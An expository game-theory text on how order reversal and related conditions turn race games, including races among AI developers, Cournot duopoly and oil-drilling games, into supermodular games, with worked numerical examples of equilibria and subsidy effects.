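# Order reversal and log-concavity conditions that turn race games into supermodular games

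## Best replies in a race and what a supermodular game guarantees

In a race game, each player chooses how much effort to spend, or how fast to move, and more effort by one player raises that player's chance of winning and lowers the others'. Economists built early versions to study firms competing for a patent and countries building up arms. The same kind of model is now applied to companies that develop artificial intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, builds on the patent-race models of Loury (1979) and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980).

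The policy implications of a race model depend largely on whether a racer who sees a rival speed up wants to speed up too or ease off. A supermodular game is, roughly, one in which every player wants to speed up when a rival does. Such games have equilibria under weak conditions, and those equilibria move in predictable directions when the game's parameters change. Many race models do not look supermodular at first, but some become so when one player's effort is counted in reverse or payoffs are replaced by their logarithms. The definitions and guarantees come first because they show why these changes are useful.

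### Best replies, complements and substitutes

Take two players with efforts $x$ and $y$, each somewhere between zero and a maximum. Player 1's payoff is

$$u_1(x,y) = V\,p(x,y) - c(x),$$

where $V$ is the value of the prize, $c(x)$ is the cost of effort, and $p(x,y)$ is the win probability, the chance that player 1 wins given both efforts. It rises in $x$ and falls in $y$. Player 2 has a payoff of the same kind with the roles exchanged. Player 1's best reply to $y$ is the effort that gives player 1 the highest payoff against $y$, and a (pure) Nash equilibrium is a pair of efforts in which each is a best reply to the other.

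Efforts are strategic complements if a player's best reply rises when the rival's effort rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced these terms for firms in markets, and distinguished the two cases by whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profit from playing more aggressively themselves.

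A rival's effort always makes player 1 worse off, because raising $y$ lowers $p$, but player 1's best reply depends on how $y$ changes the marginal value of player 1's own effort. A runner who has just lost the lead may sprint because extra effort is now worth more, or slow down because it is now worth less. The runner is worse off than before in either case.

The property that captures this is increasing differences. Player 1's payoff has increasing differences if, for any efforts $x > x'$ and any rival efforts $y > y'$,

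$$u_1(x,y) - u_1(x',y) \;\ge\; u_1(x,y') - u_1(x',y').$$

Increasing differences mean that the gain from raising $x'$ to $x$ is at least as large against a fast rival as against a slow one. For smooth payoffs, this holds exactly when the cross-partial derivative $\partial^2 u_1/\partial x\,\partial y$ is never negative. Decreasing differences reverse the inequality, so the cross-partial is never positive.

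Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, apply the test to an arms race. Each country chooses a level of arms and gets $B(x-y) - C(x)$, where $B$ is the benefit of a lead over its rival and $C$ is the cost. The cross-partial is $-B''(x-y)$. If $B$ is concave, so that an extra weapon is worth most to a country that is behind, the cross-partial is never negative and the arms levels are complements. The cost function doesn't affect the cross-partial, and Milgrom and Roberts let it have any smooth shape. If $B$ were convex, so that each addition to a lead was worth more than the one before, the sign would flip and the arms levels would be substitutes.

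### Why increasing differences make the best reply rise

The textbook way to get from the cross-partial to the best reply is to differentiate the first-order condition, which gives the best reply a slope of $-u_{xy}/u_{xx}$ (subscripts denote derivatives of $u_1$). This works only if the payoff is smooth and concave in own effort near an interior optimum. Race payoffs often don't meet these conditions. For example, a laboratory may be worth building only in full, and research with large start-up costs can lose money at half speed but be profitable at full speed.

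Donald Topkis showed in the 1970s that, under increasing differences, best replies rise or stay the same when the rival speeds up, even if payoffs are not concave. Suppose $x^*$ is a best reply to $y'$, and let $x'$ be any lower effort. Against $y'$, moving up from $x'$ to $x^*$ does not reduce player 1's payoff. If the rival speeds up to $y$, increasing differences imply that the gain from the same move is at least as large, so it is still not negative. No effort below $x^*$ therefore does better than $x^*$ against the faster rival, so player 1 has a best reply at $x^*$ or above. Where several efforts tie for best, the same comparison shows that the largest and smallest of them both rise or stay the same.

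A small made-up example has all the features that would upset the calculus. Player 1 chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, with these payoffs:

| Player 1's effort | Payoff if rival's effort is 0 | Payoff if rival's effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The rival's effort lowers player 1's payoff in every row. Against either rival, player 1's payoff is lowest at effort 1, so it is not concave in effort. But the differences are increasing. Moving from 0 to 1 lowers the payoff by 2 against the idle rival and by only 1 against the active one, while moving from 1 to 2 raises it by 1 against the idle rival and by 2 against the active one. When the rival becomes active, the best reply therefore jumps from 0 to 2, skipping 1. Under increasing differences, a best reply may jump upwards as the rival's effort rises, but never downwards.

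If an action has several parts, such as spending on staff and spending on machines, the theorem also requires that the parts be complements for the player who chooses them, so that more of one never lowers the marginal return to another. Yildiz proves this version by the same kind of comparison in *Supermodularity* (2016), a set of MIT lecture slides.

Increasing differences are sufficient but not necessary for a rising best reply. A best reply depends only on which option has the highest payoff, whereas increasing differences depend on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs. Taking the logarithm of positive payoffs changes the gaps but preserves the ranking, so the log payoffs can have increasing differences even when the original payoffs do not.

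### What a supermodular game guarantees

A game is supermodular if every player's payoff has increasing differences in own and rival actions and the parts of each action are complements in the sense just given. Each player's set of actions must also contain its own upper and lower limits, as a closed interval or a finite list of numbers does, and payoffs must be bounded above and suitably continuous. In a submodular game, every payoff instead has decreasing differences in own and rival actions.

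Topkis (1979) proved that a supermodular game has a pure Nash equilibrium and that its equilibria include a largest and a smallest. In the largest, every player's action is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts showed that these two equilibria also bound many outcomes that are not equilibria. Their argument (Theorem 5 of the paper) is a procedure that can be carried out by hand.

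Let a player's effort $x$ and the rival's effort $y$ both lie between 0 and 10, and let each player's best reply be 2 plus half of the other's effort. The payoff $(2 + y/2)\,x - x^2/2$ gives this best reply, and subtracting a loss that depends on $y$ but not on $x$ doesn't change it. The best reply to a rival who plays 10 is 7. Any effort above 7 does worse than 7 against that rival and, by increasing differences, against every slower rival too, so a rational player never goes above 7. If the rival never goes above 7, the same argument rules out efforts above 5.5, then above 4.75, and so on. Similarly, the best reply to a rival who plays 0 is 2, which rules out efforts below 2, then below 3, then below 3.5, and so on. Both sequences of bounds converge to 4, the only equilibrium.

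In general, the descending sequence stops at the largest equilibrium and the ascending one at the smallest, so the two need not meet. Every rationalizable action lies between these two equilibria. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about rivals whose own actions are rationalizable. All mixed equilibria, in which players randomize, and all correlated equilibria, in which they condition on shared signals, also lie between the two. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) recounts how Echenique (2007) turned this kind of one-directional adjustment into an algorithm that finds every equilibrium.

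The same bounds hold for players who learn from past play instead of reasoning about the game. Milgrom and Roberts (Theorem 8) consider any process in which players eventually stop using actions that they could not justify by their rivals' recent play. This includes players who respond only to their rivals' last move, players who track the long-run frequencies of past moves, and Bayesian learners. In a supermodular game, all of them end up playing between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. This is useful because Shapley showed in 1964 that play can cycle forever when players track frequencies, even in a two-player game with finitely many actions.

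How useful these bounds are depends on how far apart the largest and smallest equilibria are. Milgrom and Roberts concede that in some games the lowest possible actions and the highest possible actions are both equilibria, so the bounds exclude nothing. But in the version of their arms race where stocks of arms build up and depreciate over time and investment has a rising convex cost, only one equilibrium is symmetric, with both countries following the same strategy. The largest and smallest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are always symmetric, so here they coincide and the bounds exclude everything else.

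When a race has several equilibria, every racer does best in the smallest and slowest one, because each is worse off when the others put in more effort (a case of Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 7). Whether the public also prefers that equilibrium depends on what the race produces.

### A push on the racers

The guarantee that matters for policy concerns comparative statics, the study of how equilibrium actions change with a parameter. Let $t$ be a subsidy, and suppose that a higher $t$ raises some players' marginal return to effort and lowers nobody's. Then, by Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6, the smallest and largest equilibria both rise or stay the same as $t$ increases. This is because a higher $t$ raises each best reply or leaves it unchanged, and no player's best reply falls when other players' actions rise, so the two sequences above converge to points no lower than before.

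An equilibrium between the lowest and the highest can fall when $t$ rises. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) reports two results that make this much less of a problem. If players are at any equilibrium when $t$ rises and then keep adjusting by best replies, they end at an equilibrium at least as high. And an equilibrium that shifts continuously with $t$ but fails to rise with it is unstable.

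There is no such theorem for substitutes, and the following example shows why. In the earlier race, the best reply is 2 plus half of the rival's effort. In a second race, where efforts are substitutes, the best reply is 6 minus half of the rival's effort. Both races have their equilibrium at 4 and 4. The left-hand column lists the amounts by which a policy directly raises the best replies.

| Direct push on players 1 and 2 | Change in efforts, complements | Change in efforts, substitutes |
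|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2.00 and +2.00 | +0.67 and +0.67 |
| 1 and 0 | +1.33 and +0.67 | +1.33 and −0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | +3.33 and +4.67 | −0.67 and +3.33 |

In the top row, both players receive the same push. Under complements, each player adds 1, then another half because the rival added 1, then a quarter, and so on, so the total response is twice the push. Under substitutes, the series is 1 minus a half plus a quarter and so on, so the total is two thirds of the push. In the middle row, only player 1 receives a subsidy. Player 1 responds identically in both races, so an observer can tell them apart only by watching the rival, who does more under complements and less under substitutes.

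In the bottom row, the policy raises both players' marginal return to effort, but under substitutes player 1 slows down because the indirect effect of a much faster rival outweighs the direct effect. Likewise, if a regulator tries to slow both players with a tax on speed that falls three times as heavily on player 2, player 1 speeds up. Under complements, neither reversal can happen.

The sign matters just as much for how firms position themselves in advance. Bulow and colleagues found that under complements firms strategically underinvest in fixed costs. Earlier studies, which looked at the total profits of potential entrants, had stressed excess capacity.

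Whether actions are complements depends on the sign of a cross-partial derivative, which in turn depends on the payoff formula the modeler chose. In the arms race, the sign depended on the curvature of $B$. Bulow and colleagues point out that either sign is possible whether firms compete in prices or in quantities. Linear demand makes prices complements, and constant-elasticity demand can make quantities complements as well. Vives and Vravosinos raise a related worry about the order of the actions, the convention about what counts as "more". The theory of complements applies rather narrowly if the order is part of the game, but much more widely if the researcher can choose it.

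Some of these choices only affect labeling. A firm that slows down when its rival speeds up does so however an economist labels its speed. Others, such as the shape of $B$, are assumptions about the world and may be wrong. When a race model shows substitutes, the result may therefore reflect the race itself or how the model's author wrote down the actions and payoffs.

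## Reversing one player's order in a two-player race

A two-player race in which efforts are strategic substitutes becomes a supermodular game when one player's efforts are ranked in reverse, so that less effort counts as the "higher" action. This is the mildest way to rewrite a race because it leaves the players' options and payoffs unchanged. Vives and Vravosinos trace the result to Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*.

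### How the reversal works

The standard example is linear Cournot duopoly, a model in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. Call the outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The payoffs are

$$u_i(x_1,x_2) = x_i(a - x_1 - x_2) - c_i x_i,$$

where $c_i$ is firm $i$'s cost per unit and $a$ is the price at which buyers want nothing. Output plays the part of effort here. Each firm's output reduces the other's profit, and it also reduces what the other would earn from one more unit. The cross-partial derivative is $-1$ in both payoffs, so both have decreasing differences. For $x_1 > x_1'$ and $x_2 > x_2'$,

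$$u_1(x_1,x_2) - u_1(x_1',x_2) \;\le\; u_1(x_1,x_2') - u_1(x_1',x_2').$$

If we now describe player 2's action by $z = -x_2$, the lower output $x_2'$ has the higher $z$. The same inequality then means that player 1 gains more from raising $x_1'$ to $x_1$ when $z$ is high than when it is low, which is the definition of increasing differences in $x_1$ and $z$. Replacing $x_2$ by $-z$ multiplies the cross-partial by $-1$, changing it from $-1$ to $+1$.

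Reversing the order on player 2's action also flips the sign of the cross-partial between the two players' actions in player 2's own payoff. In either player's payoff, this cross-partial takes one derivative with respect to each player's action, so the reversal introduces one minus sign. If player 2's action has several parts, we reverse all of them together. The cross-partial between two of those parts then gets two minus signs, which cancel, so parts that were complements remain complements.

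Reversing one player's order turns decreasing differences into increasing differences, and vice versa, in both payoffs, so it makes the game supermodular only if both payoffs originally had decreasing differences. If player 1 speeds up when player 2 does, but player 2 slows down when player 1 speeds up, the reversal still leaves one payoff with increasing differences and the other with decreasing differences.

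This excludes a large family of races. Suppose player 1's payoff is $V p(x_1,x_2) - c(x_1)$ and one of the two players is certain to win. Player 2's chance of winning is then $1-p$, so the cross-partials of the two payoffs are $V p_{12}$ and $-V p_{12}$, where $p_{12}$ is the cross-partial of $p$. These have opposite signs wherever $p_{12}$ is nonzero, and no reversal can make both positive. Reversing one player's order can help only if the players' gains do not add up to a constant, for instance because both may fail or because their combined effort reduces the prize, as it does in Cournot duopoly.

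*Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) describes a three-player tournament in which every player may fail. In a two-player version, each player succeeds with a probability equal to its effort. A player who succeeds alone takes the reward $r$, and if both succeed, each gets it with probability one half. Player 1's expected payoff is $r\,x_1(1 - x_2/2)$ minus the cost of effort. The cross-partial is $-r/2$ for both players, so reversing one player's order makes the race supermodular. This generally doesn't work with three or more players, so Yildiz limits it to duopoly.

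### Composing two falling best replies

Vives's other argument does not reverse either player's order. Suppose each player's best reply falls as the other's effort rises. Let $h(x_1)$ be player 1's best reply to player 2's best reply to $x_1$. Then $h$ is a rising function, because a higher $x_1$ lowers player 2's effort, which raises player 1's best reply. Any effort with $h(x_1) = x_1$, together with player 2's best reply to it, is a Nash equilibrium.

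A rising function from an interval into itself always has such a point, even if the function jumps. At the bottom of the interval $h(x_1)$ is at least $x_1$, and at the top it is at most $x_1$. To cross from above $x_1$ to below it without ever equalling it, $h(x_1)$ would have to jump downwards, but a rising function can only jump upwards. This is the one-dimensional case of Tarski's fixed-point theorem.

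Let $a = 12$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 3$, with efforts between 0 and 9, so that each player earns $x_i(9 - x_1 - x_2)$ and the best reply is half of what remains when the rival's effort is taken from 9. Then add a start-up cost of 6, which a player pays only if it makes some effort. The best reply is still half the remainder while the rival's effort stays below about 4.1, but beyond that point the race doesn't repay the start-up cost and the player drops from an effort of about 2.45 to zero. The composed function has three pieces:

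| Player 1's starting effort | $h(x_1)$ |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | 0 |
| from 0.80 to 4.10 | $(9 + x_1)/4$, rising from 2.45 to 3.28 |
| above 4.10 | 4.5 |

It jumps twice, both times upwards, and equals the starting effort at 0, 3 and 4.5. The race therefore has three equilibria: player 1 runs alone at 4.5, both run at 3, or player 2 runs alone at 4.5.

Neither proof requires concave payoffs. The usual existence proof for Nash equilibrium relies on best replies without gaps, and modelers normally get these by assuming that payoffs are concave in own effort. For Cournot duopoly, Milgrom and Roberts credit Vives with showing that one reversed order is enough for arbitrary continuous cost functions, as long as an increase in one firm's output reduces the other's marginal revenue. Costs per unit may fall with scale, or fall and then rise. (A start-up cost also makes the payoff jump at zero effort,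 but in a direction that the theory allows.)

### One player high, the other low

A supermodular game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. With player 2's order reversed, the largest has player 1's highest equilibrium effort and player 2's lowest, and the smallest has player 1's lowest and player 2's highest. In the race with the start-up cost, these are the two equilibria in which only one player runs.

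The bounds on rational play and on learning also carry over. Without the start-up cost, no player has reason to choose an effort above 4.5, the best reply to a rival who does nothing. Against a rival who never goes above 4.5, no effort below 2.25 makes sense, and against a rival who never goes below 2.25, no effort above 3.375 does. The next lower bound is about 2.81, and the bounds converge to 3. An upper limit on one player's effort raises the lower limit on the other's, whereas under complements it would lower the upper limit. The elimination works equally well either way, and players who learn from past play both end up at 3.

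With the start-up cost, the theorem rules out only efforts above 4.5, because both players' efforts lie between 0 and 4.5 in the extreme equilibria. Whether the players end up sharing the race or leaving it to one of them depends on how they begin.

They also disagree about which outcome is best:

| Equilibrium efforts of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 0 | 14.25 | 0 |
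| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 4.5 | 0 | 14.25 |

Under complements, every racer would gain from agreeing on the slowest equilibrium, but here the two players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts derive both this conflict and the common ranking under complements from their Theorem 7. In the new order, a higher action by player 2 means less effort and helps player 1, while a higher action by player 1 hurts player 2. The largest equilibrium is therefore the best for player 1 and the worst for player 2.

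Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, reach the same conclusion without reversing either player's order. They prove that when efforts are substitutes, no equilibrium has every player's effort at least as high as in another. With two players who each choose a single number, this means that whenever player 1's effort is higher in one equilibrium than in another, player 2's is lower. The equilibria can therefore be ranked from the one where player 1's effort is highest to the one where player 2's is highest.

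The reversal also rules out the shortcut used for the arms race, where having only one symmetric equilibrium was enough to show that there were no others. The shortcut fails because a race between identical players is no longer symmetric once one player's effort is counted backwards. The start-up example has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, at 3 and 3, but it also has two equilibria in which one of the identical players gives up. Solving the model by setting the two efforts equal would miss those two.

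### Waiting for the other firm to drill

Efforts can also be substitutes because one player's effort does part of the other's work. In Hendricks and Kovenock's *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (1989), two oil firms hold leases in the same area. Milgrom and Roberts use a simplified version in which the firms' tracts have the same unknown value $v$, and each firm has a private geological report about it. Drilling costs $c$. A firm can drill at once or wait a period. If it waits while the other drills, it sees the result and drills only if $v > c$, so its payoff is $\max(0, v-c)$, discounted for the delay. If neither drills at the start, the game ends and both get nothing.

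Suppose there are no private reports, drilling yields a profit of 6 or a loss of 4 with equal probability, and waiting a period reduces the value of a profit by a tenth. Drilling at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0 if the other firm also waits, but 2.7 if it drills, because the waiting firm then earns the reduced profit if there is oil and avoids the loss if there isn't. The gain from drilling at once rather than waiting is therefore $+1$ against a firm that waits and $-1.7$ against a firm that drills. These are decreasing differences, and they lead to two pure equilibria, in each of which one firm drills at once and the other waits.

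With private reports, a strategy is a rule that fixes which reports lead the firm to drill. Milgrom and Roberts order the rules so that drilling on more reports is a higher action for one firm and a lower action for the other. Firm 1's payoff then has increasing differences for every combination of oil value and reports. Averaging over the combinations preserves increasing differences, so the game is supermodular. The argument does not require actions to be continuous quantities.

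As in Cournot duopoly, the firms prefer different equilibria, but for the opposite reason. A Cournot firm prefers the equilibrium where its own output is highest, while an oil firm prefers the one where the other firm drills most often, because the other's well supplies free information. Since one firm's effort helps the other, the drilling game is hardly a race by the usual definition. The reversal still works, because decreasing differences do not depend on whether a rival's effort helps or hurts. Hendricks and Porter similarly model exploration of federal offshore leases as a war of attrition, in which firms with marginal leases hold back to learn from others' wells but learn nothing if they all hold back.

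Hendricks and Kovenock find that such firms tend to drill too little when they think a large pool of oil is unlikely, and too much when they think it is likely. Well-defined property rights in the information, with bargaining over it, can correct the underinvestment but not the overinvestment, because firms have an incentive to withhold their private reports. The signs of the cross-partials therefore do not determine whether the players are doing too much or too little.

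### Which policies the reversed game can sign

The reversal makes the best replies increasing in the new coordinates, but it doesn't change how the players behave. When player 2 in the Cournot race raises its effort by 1, player 1 still cuts its own by a half. In the new coordinates, $z$ and $x_1$ both fall, so they move in the same direction.

The relabeling matters more for comparative statics. The theorem about policy applies only if the policy raises each player's return to a higher action or leaves it unchanged, and "higher" now means less effort for player 2. A subsidy of $t$ per unit of effort adds $t x_1$ to player 1's payoff and $t x_2 = -tz$ to player 2's, so it raises the return to $x_1$ but lowers the return to $z$. A subsidy to both players thus fails the theorem's condition, as does a tax on both. Roy and Sabarwal (2010) also note that when an order is reversed, the single-crossing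 property, an ordinal counterpart of increasing differences, can fail between a player's action and the parameter.

The theorem does give the direction of the effect when a policy favors one side. A subsidy for player 1 alone, or a tax on player 2 alone, weakly raises player 1's effort and weakly lowers player 2's in both the largest and smallest equilibria. This result is useful to a government that wants its own firm to win.

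The theorem doesn't determine whether total effort rises or falls, and it may fall even though the policy is a pure subsidy. In the race with the start-up cost, suppose both players are at 3 and player 1 receives a subsidy of 1.8 per unit. If both stayed in, their efforts would be (4.2, 2.4). But at 2.4 player 2 no longer covers the start-up cost, so it leaves, and player 1 settles at 5.4. Total effort therefore falls from 6 to 5.4. The only equilibrium is now (5.4, 0), which replaces both extreme equilibria, (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5), as the theorem requires.

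### Splitting a subsidy

Many policies push both racers the same way but not equally hard. A research subsidy may suit one firm's methods better than the other's, for example. In the Cournot race without start-up costs, the equilibrium is

$$x_1 = \frac{a - 2c_1 + c_2}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a - 2c_2 + c_1}{3},$$

as long as both efforts are positive. Each player's own cost counts twice as much as the rival's, and in the opposite direction. Now let a regulator pay a subsidy of $t$ per unit, of which player 2 gets the share $s$ and player 1 the rest. Player 2's cost falls by $st$ and player 1's by $(1-s)t$, so

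$$\Delta x_1 = \frac{(2-3s)\,t}{3}, \qquad \Delta x_2 = \frac{(3s-1)\,t}{3}.$$

Player 2's effort rises only if its share exceeds one third. With $a = 12$, both costs equal to 3 and a subsidy of $t = 3$, both efforts start at 3 and change as follows.

| Player 2's share | Subsidies to players 1 and 2 | New efforts | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 0 | 5 and 2 | +2 and −1 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 and 0.6 | 4.4 and 2.6 | +1.4 and −0.4 |
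| 1/3 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 3 | +1 and 0 |
| 2/5 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 3.8 and 3.2 | +0.8 and +0.2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | +0.5 and +0.5 |

A share of two fifths raises both efforts. With a share of one fifth, player 2 reduces its effort despite its subsidy, like the player with the smaller push in the earlier race with substitutes. Total effort rises by 1 in every row, so the total alone does not distinguish the cases.

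The example follows Roy and Sabarwal, who give both firms the same cost and describe the split by firm 1's share. Both efforts rise, or one rises and the other doesn't change, exactly when that share lies between one third and two thirds. Their opening case gives firm 1 three fifths and firm 2 two fifths, as in the fourth row of the table. The thresholds are the same when the costs differ, because initial costs affect the starting efforts but not how they change. Roy and Sabarwal also suggest interpreting $t$ as a technological improvement that the two firms absorb to different degrees. On that interpretation, the firm that absorbs less of the improvement may reduce its effort.

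The threshold of one third comes from a balance between a direct and an indirect effect. Per unit of $t$, the subsidy directly raises the value of player 2's effort by $s$. It also raises player 1's best reply by $(1-s)/2$, and each unit of player 1's effort lowers the value of player 2's by 1. The direct effect wins if $s > (1-s)/2$, that is, if $s > 1/3$. For smooth payoffs with a unique best reply, Roy and Sabarwal's general test for player 2 is

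$$\frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_2\,\partial t} \;+\; \frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_2\,\partial x_1}\left(-\,\frac{\partial^2 u_1/\partial x_1\partial t}{\partial^2 u_1/\partial x_1^2}\right) > 0,$$

with the same condition, roles exchanged, for player 1. The first term is the direct effect. The second is player 1's immediate response to the policy, multiplied by what that response does to the value of player 2's effort.

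The test uses only one round of responses, although the players would go on adjusting to each other. The row with a share of two fifths shows why most clearly. Starting from 3 and 3, the subsidized players would first choose 3.9 and 3.6. Their replies to those efforts would be 3.6 and 3.15, still above 3. So if both efforts lie between the old equilibrium and the first response, the best replies do too, and that range must contain an equilibrium, which is at 3.8 and 3.2. With a share of one fifth, the first responses are 4.2 and 3.3, and player 2's reply to 4.2 is 2.7, which is below the original 3.

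Roy and Sabarwal use the continuity of best replies to show that an equilibrium exists inside the range, but they note that any other guarantee of existence would do. When two players each choose a single number, composing their best replies gives such a guarantee. The composed function is increasing and maps player 1's part of the range into itself, so it has a fixed point there even if the best replies jump. The reversal is therefore useful in studying common subsidies because it proves that an equilibrium exists in the range, while the comparison of direct and indirect effects shows that the range lies above the old efforts.

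The same comparison applies to a race to exploit a fishery, another of Roy and Sabarwal's examples. Two players divide their money between fishing, where returns diminish with their combined investment, and an outside option that pays player $i$ a constant return $r_i$. They overfish if left alone, so suppose a regulator raises both outside returns by the same percentage to draw money away. The push on each player is proportional to $r_i$, and both fish less only if neither outside return is more than twice the other. This is the one-third rule again, since $r_2 > r_1/2$ means that player 2 receives more than a third of the total push.

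Other races have no such limit. In the tournament where both players may succeed, a larger reward directly raises each player's expected prize and indirectly gives each a rival who tries harder. For player 1, the direct effect minus the indirect one is proportional to $1 - x_2$, which is positive whenever player 2 is not certain to succeed. A larger reward therefore makes both players try harder, even though their efforts are strategic substitutes and even if their costs differ widely. Roy and Sabarwal prove the same for three or more players.

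A weaker guarantee needs no test. Roy and Sabarwal (2007), extending Villas-Boas (1997), show that when a policy raises the players' best replies and efforts are substitutes, no new equilibrium is smaller than an old one in the ordinary order. A subsidy to both racers may therefore slow one of them, but only if the other speeds up, and a tax on both cannot make both go faster.

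## Three or more racers, and how freely an order may be chosen

When three racers are all substitutes for one another, reversing orders no longer makes the game supermodular. Vives and Vravosinos's definition of a supermodular game requires a nonnegative cross-partial derivative for every pair of players. Two substitutes become complements only if we reverse the order of exactly one of them. Each order has only two possible directions, so at least two of the three players always share a direction and remain substitutes. For example, reversing player 2 makes the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 complements but leaves players 1 and 3 substitutes. Reversing player 3 as well makes 1–3 complements but turns 2–3 back into substitutes.

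In symbols, let $\sigma_i$ be $-1$ if we reverse player $i$'s order and $+1$ if we don't. The cross-partial between players $i$ and $j$ is then multiplied by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. Going round the three pairs, these factors multiply to

$$(\sigma_1\sigma_2)(\sigma_2\sigma_3)(\sigma_3\sigma_1) = \sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,\sigma_3^2 = 1,$$

so no choice of reversals changes the product of the three signs. That product is $-1$ for three substitutes and $+1$ for three complements.

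### A race with no equilibrium

Some three-player races with strategic substitutes have no pure Nash equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal (2012) constructed a game of this kind in *Characterizing stability properties in games with strategic substitutes*. No ordering of the actions can make such a race supermodular, because every supermodular game has a pure equilibrium and reordering the actions cannot create one.

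A made-up race has the same property. Three firms each decide whether to launch a crash program. Launching is worth 3 to a firm, less 4 if its closest rival also launches and less 1 if the other rival does. Firm 1's closest rival is firm 2, firm 2's is firm 3, and firm 3's is firm 1. Any two firms' launches are substitutes, and each firm wants to launch exactly when its closest rival does not. If firm 1 launches, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 launches, and firm 1 would do better to stay out. If firm 1 stays out, firm 3 launches, so firm 2 stays out, and firm 1 would do better to launch.

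With two players, composing the best replies proved that an equilibrium exists, because the composition of two decreasing functions is increasing. The composition of three is decreasing, and it can jump past the point where it would have equalled the starting effort.

Many races among three players whose efforts are strategic substitutes still have equilibria. Cournot games with many firms have them under mild conditions, which can be proved by working with total output. But the bounds on rational play can be much weaker than with two players. Suppose three firms each earn $x_i(9 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, so that a firm's best reply is $(9 - s)/2$ when its rivals' efforts total $s$. The only equilibrium is 2.25 each. No firm has reason to go above 4.5, but if two firms choose 4.5, the third's best reply is zero. Elimination therefore stops with every effort from 0 to 4.5 remaining, whereas with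 two firms it continued until only the equilibrium was left.

Roy and Sabarwal proved that one calculation is enough to tell whether a game of substitutes has this problem. All players start at the lowest effort and repeatedly give their best replies to the previous round. If this sequence converges, every adaptive learning process converges to the same equilibrium, and elimination leaves only that equilibrium. In the three-firm race, the sequence alternates between 0 and 4.5 forever.

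### Two camps

Reversal can still work with three or more players if some pairs are complements or don't interact. The players must be divisible into two groups, with complements inside each group and substitutes across groups. We then reverse the order for everyone in one group. As in the two-player case, both members of a pair must also respond to each other in the same direction.

If players are drawn as points and their interactions as links marked plus or minus, reversal works exactly when every closed loop contains an even number of minus signs. Graph theorists call such a pattern balanced. One can test a race by fixing one player's order and following the links outwards, keeping the direction across a plus and switching it across a minus. Reversal fails if two routes lead to opposite orders for the same player.

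Two allied developers race against one rival. The allies share research, so each one's effort makes the other's more productive, while each ally's effort and the rival's are strategic substitutes. The triangle of pairwise interactions has two minus signs, both involving the rival, so reversing the order on the rival's effort makes the game supermodular. Suppose an ally's best reply rises by a quarter of any increase in its partner's effort and falls by a quarter of any increase in the rival's, while the rival's best reply falls by a quarter of any increase in either ally's effort. A subsidy that directly raises one ally's best reply by 1 then changes that ally's effort by $+1.2$, its partner's by $+0.4$ and the rival's by $-0.4$. The theorem about policy gives the directions of these changes but not their sizes. As with two players, it gives no directions for a subsidy to everyone.

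In the other case, a middle racer interacts with two outside racers, who don't interact directly with each other. The middle racer might sell in two regions, while each of the others sells in only one. The two interactions have minus signs and form no closed loop, so reversing the middle racer's order makes both signs positive. A subsidy to one outside racer slows the middle racer, which speeds up the other outside racer.

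In the table, the two outside racers also begin to compete with each other. The middle racer and each outside racer cut their best replies by half of any increase in the other's effort, while the two outside racers respond to each other with strength $w$. The policy directly raises player 1's best reply by 1.

| Strength $w$ of the link between the outside racers | Player 1 (outside) | Player 2 (middle) | Player 3 (outside) |
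|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.50 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.10 | +1.39 | −0.83 | +0.28 |
| 0.25 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any positive $w$ closes the triangle with a third minus sign, and no reversal then makes the game supermodular. The push from player 1 reaches player 3 by two routes. The direct one lowers player 3's effort by $w$ per unit, and the one through the middle raises it by a half of a half, so player 3 speeds up only if $w$ is below a quarter. In a balanced race, all routes between two players carry the same sign, so there is nothing to weigh up. In an unbalanced one, the direction depends on magnitudes. (A very weak third link changes little in practice, as the second row shows, but the theorem no longer covers it.)

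Barthel and Hoffmann (2020), in *Characterizing monotone games*, prove that the two-group condition is necessary and sufficient for reversal to turn a game into one of complements. One of their examples comes from a model of crime in networks. Criminals compete for territory, which makes their crime levels substitutes, but partners also lower each other's costs. The cross-partial is $-\alpha$ for two criminals who are not partners and $-\alpha + c\phi$ for two who are, where $\alpha$ measures the competition, $c$ the unit cost of crime and $\phi$ the help from a partner. If the help outweighs the competition and the criminals form two gangs whose members are all partners, reversing one gang's order gives a game of complements. With three gangs, reversal would fail because one member of each would form a triangle of substitutes, and the same goes for research alliances.

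Their corollary, which is more restrictive for race models, covers games in which each player responds in the same direction to all of its rivals, though that direction may differ between players. If such a game isn't already one of complements, reversal can make it one only if it is a two-player game of substitutes. A race for a single prize, in which every racer meets every other in the same way, is usually a game of the kind the corollary covers. Where the links do vary in sign, balance quickly becomes rare as the number of racers grows. If all pairs interact, half of the possible sign patterns are balanced with three racers, an eighth with four and one in 64 with five.

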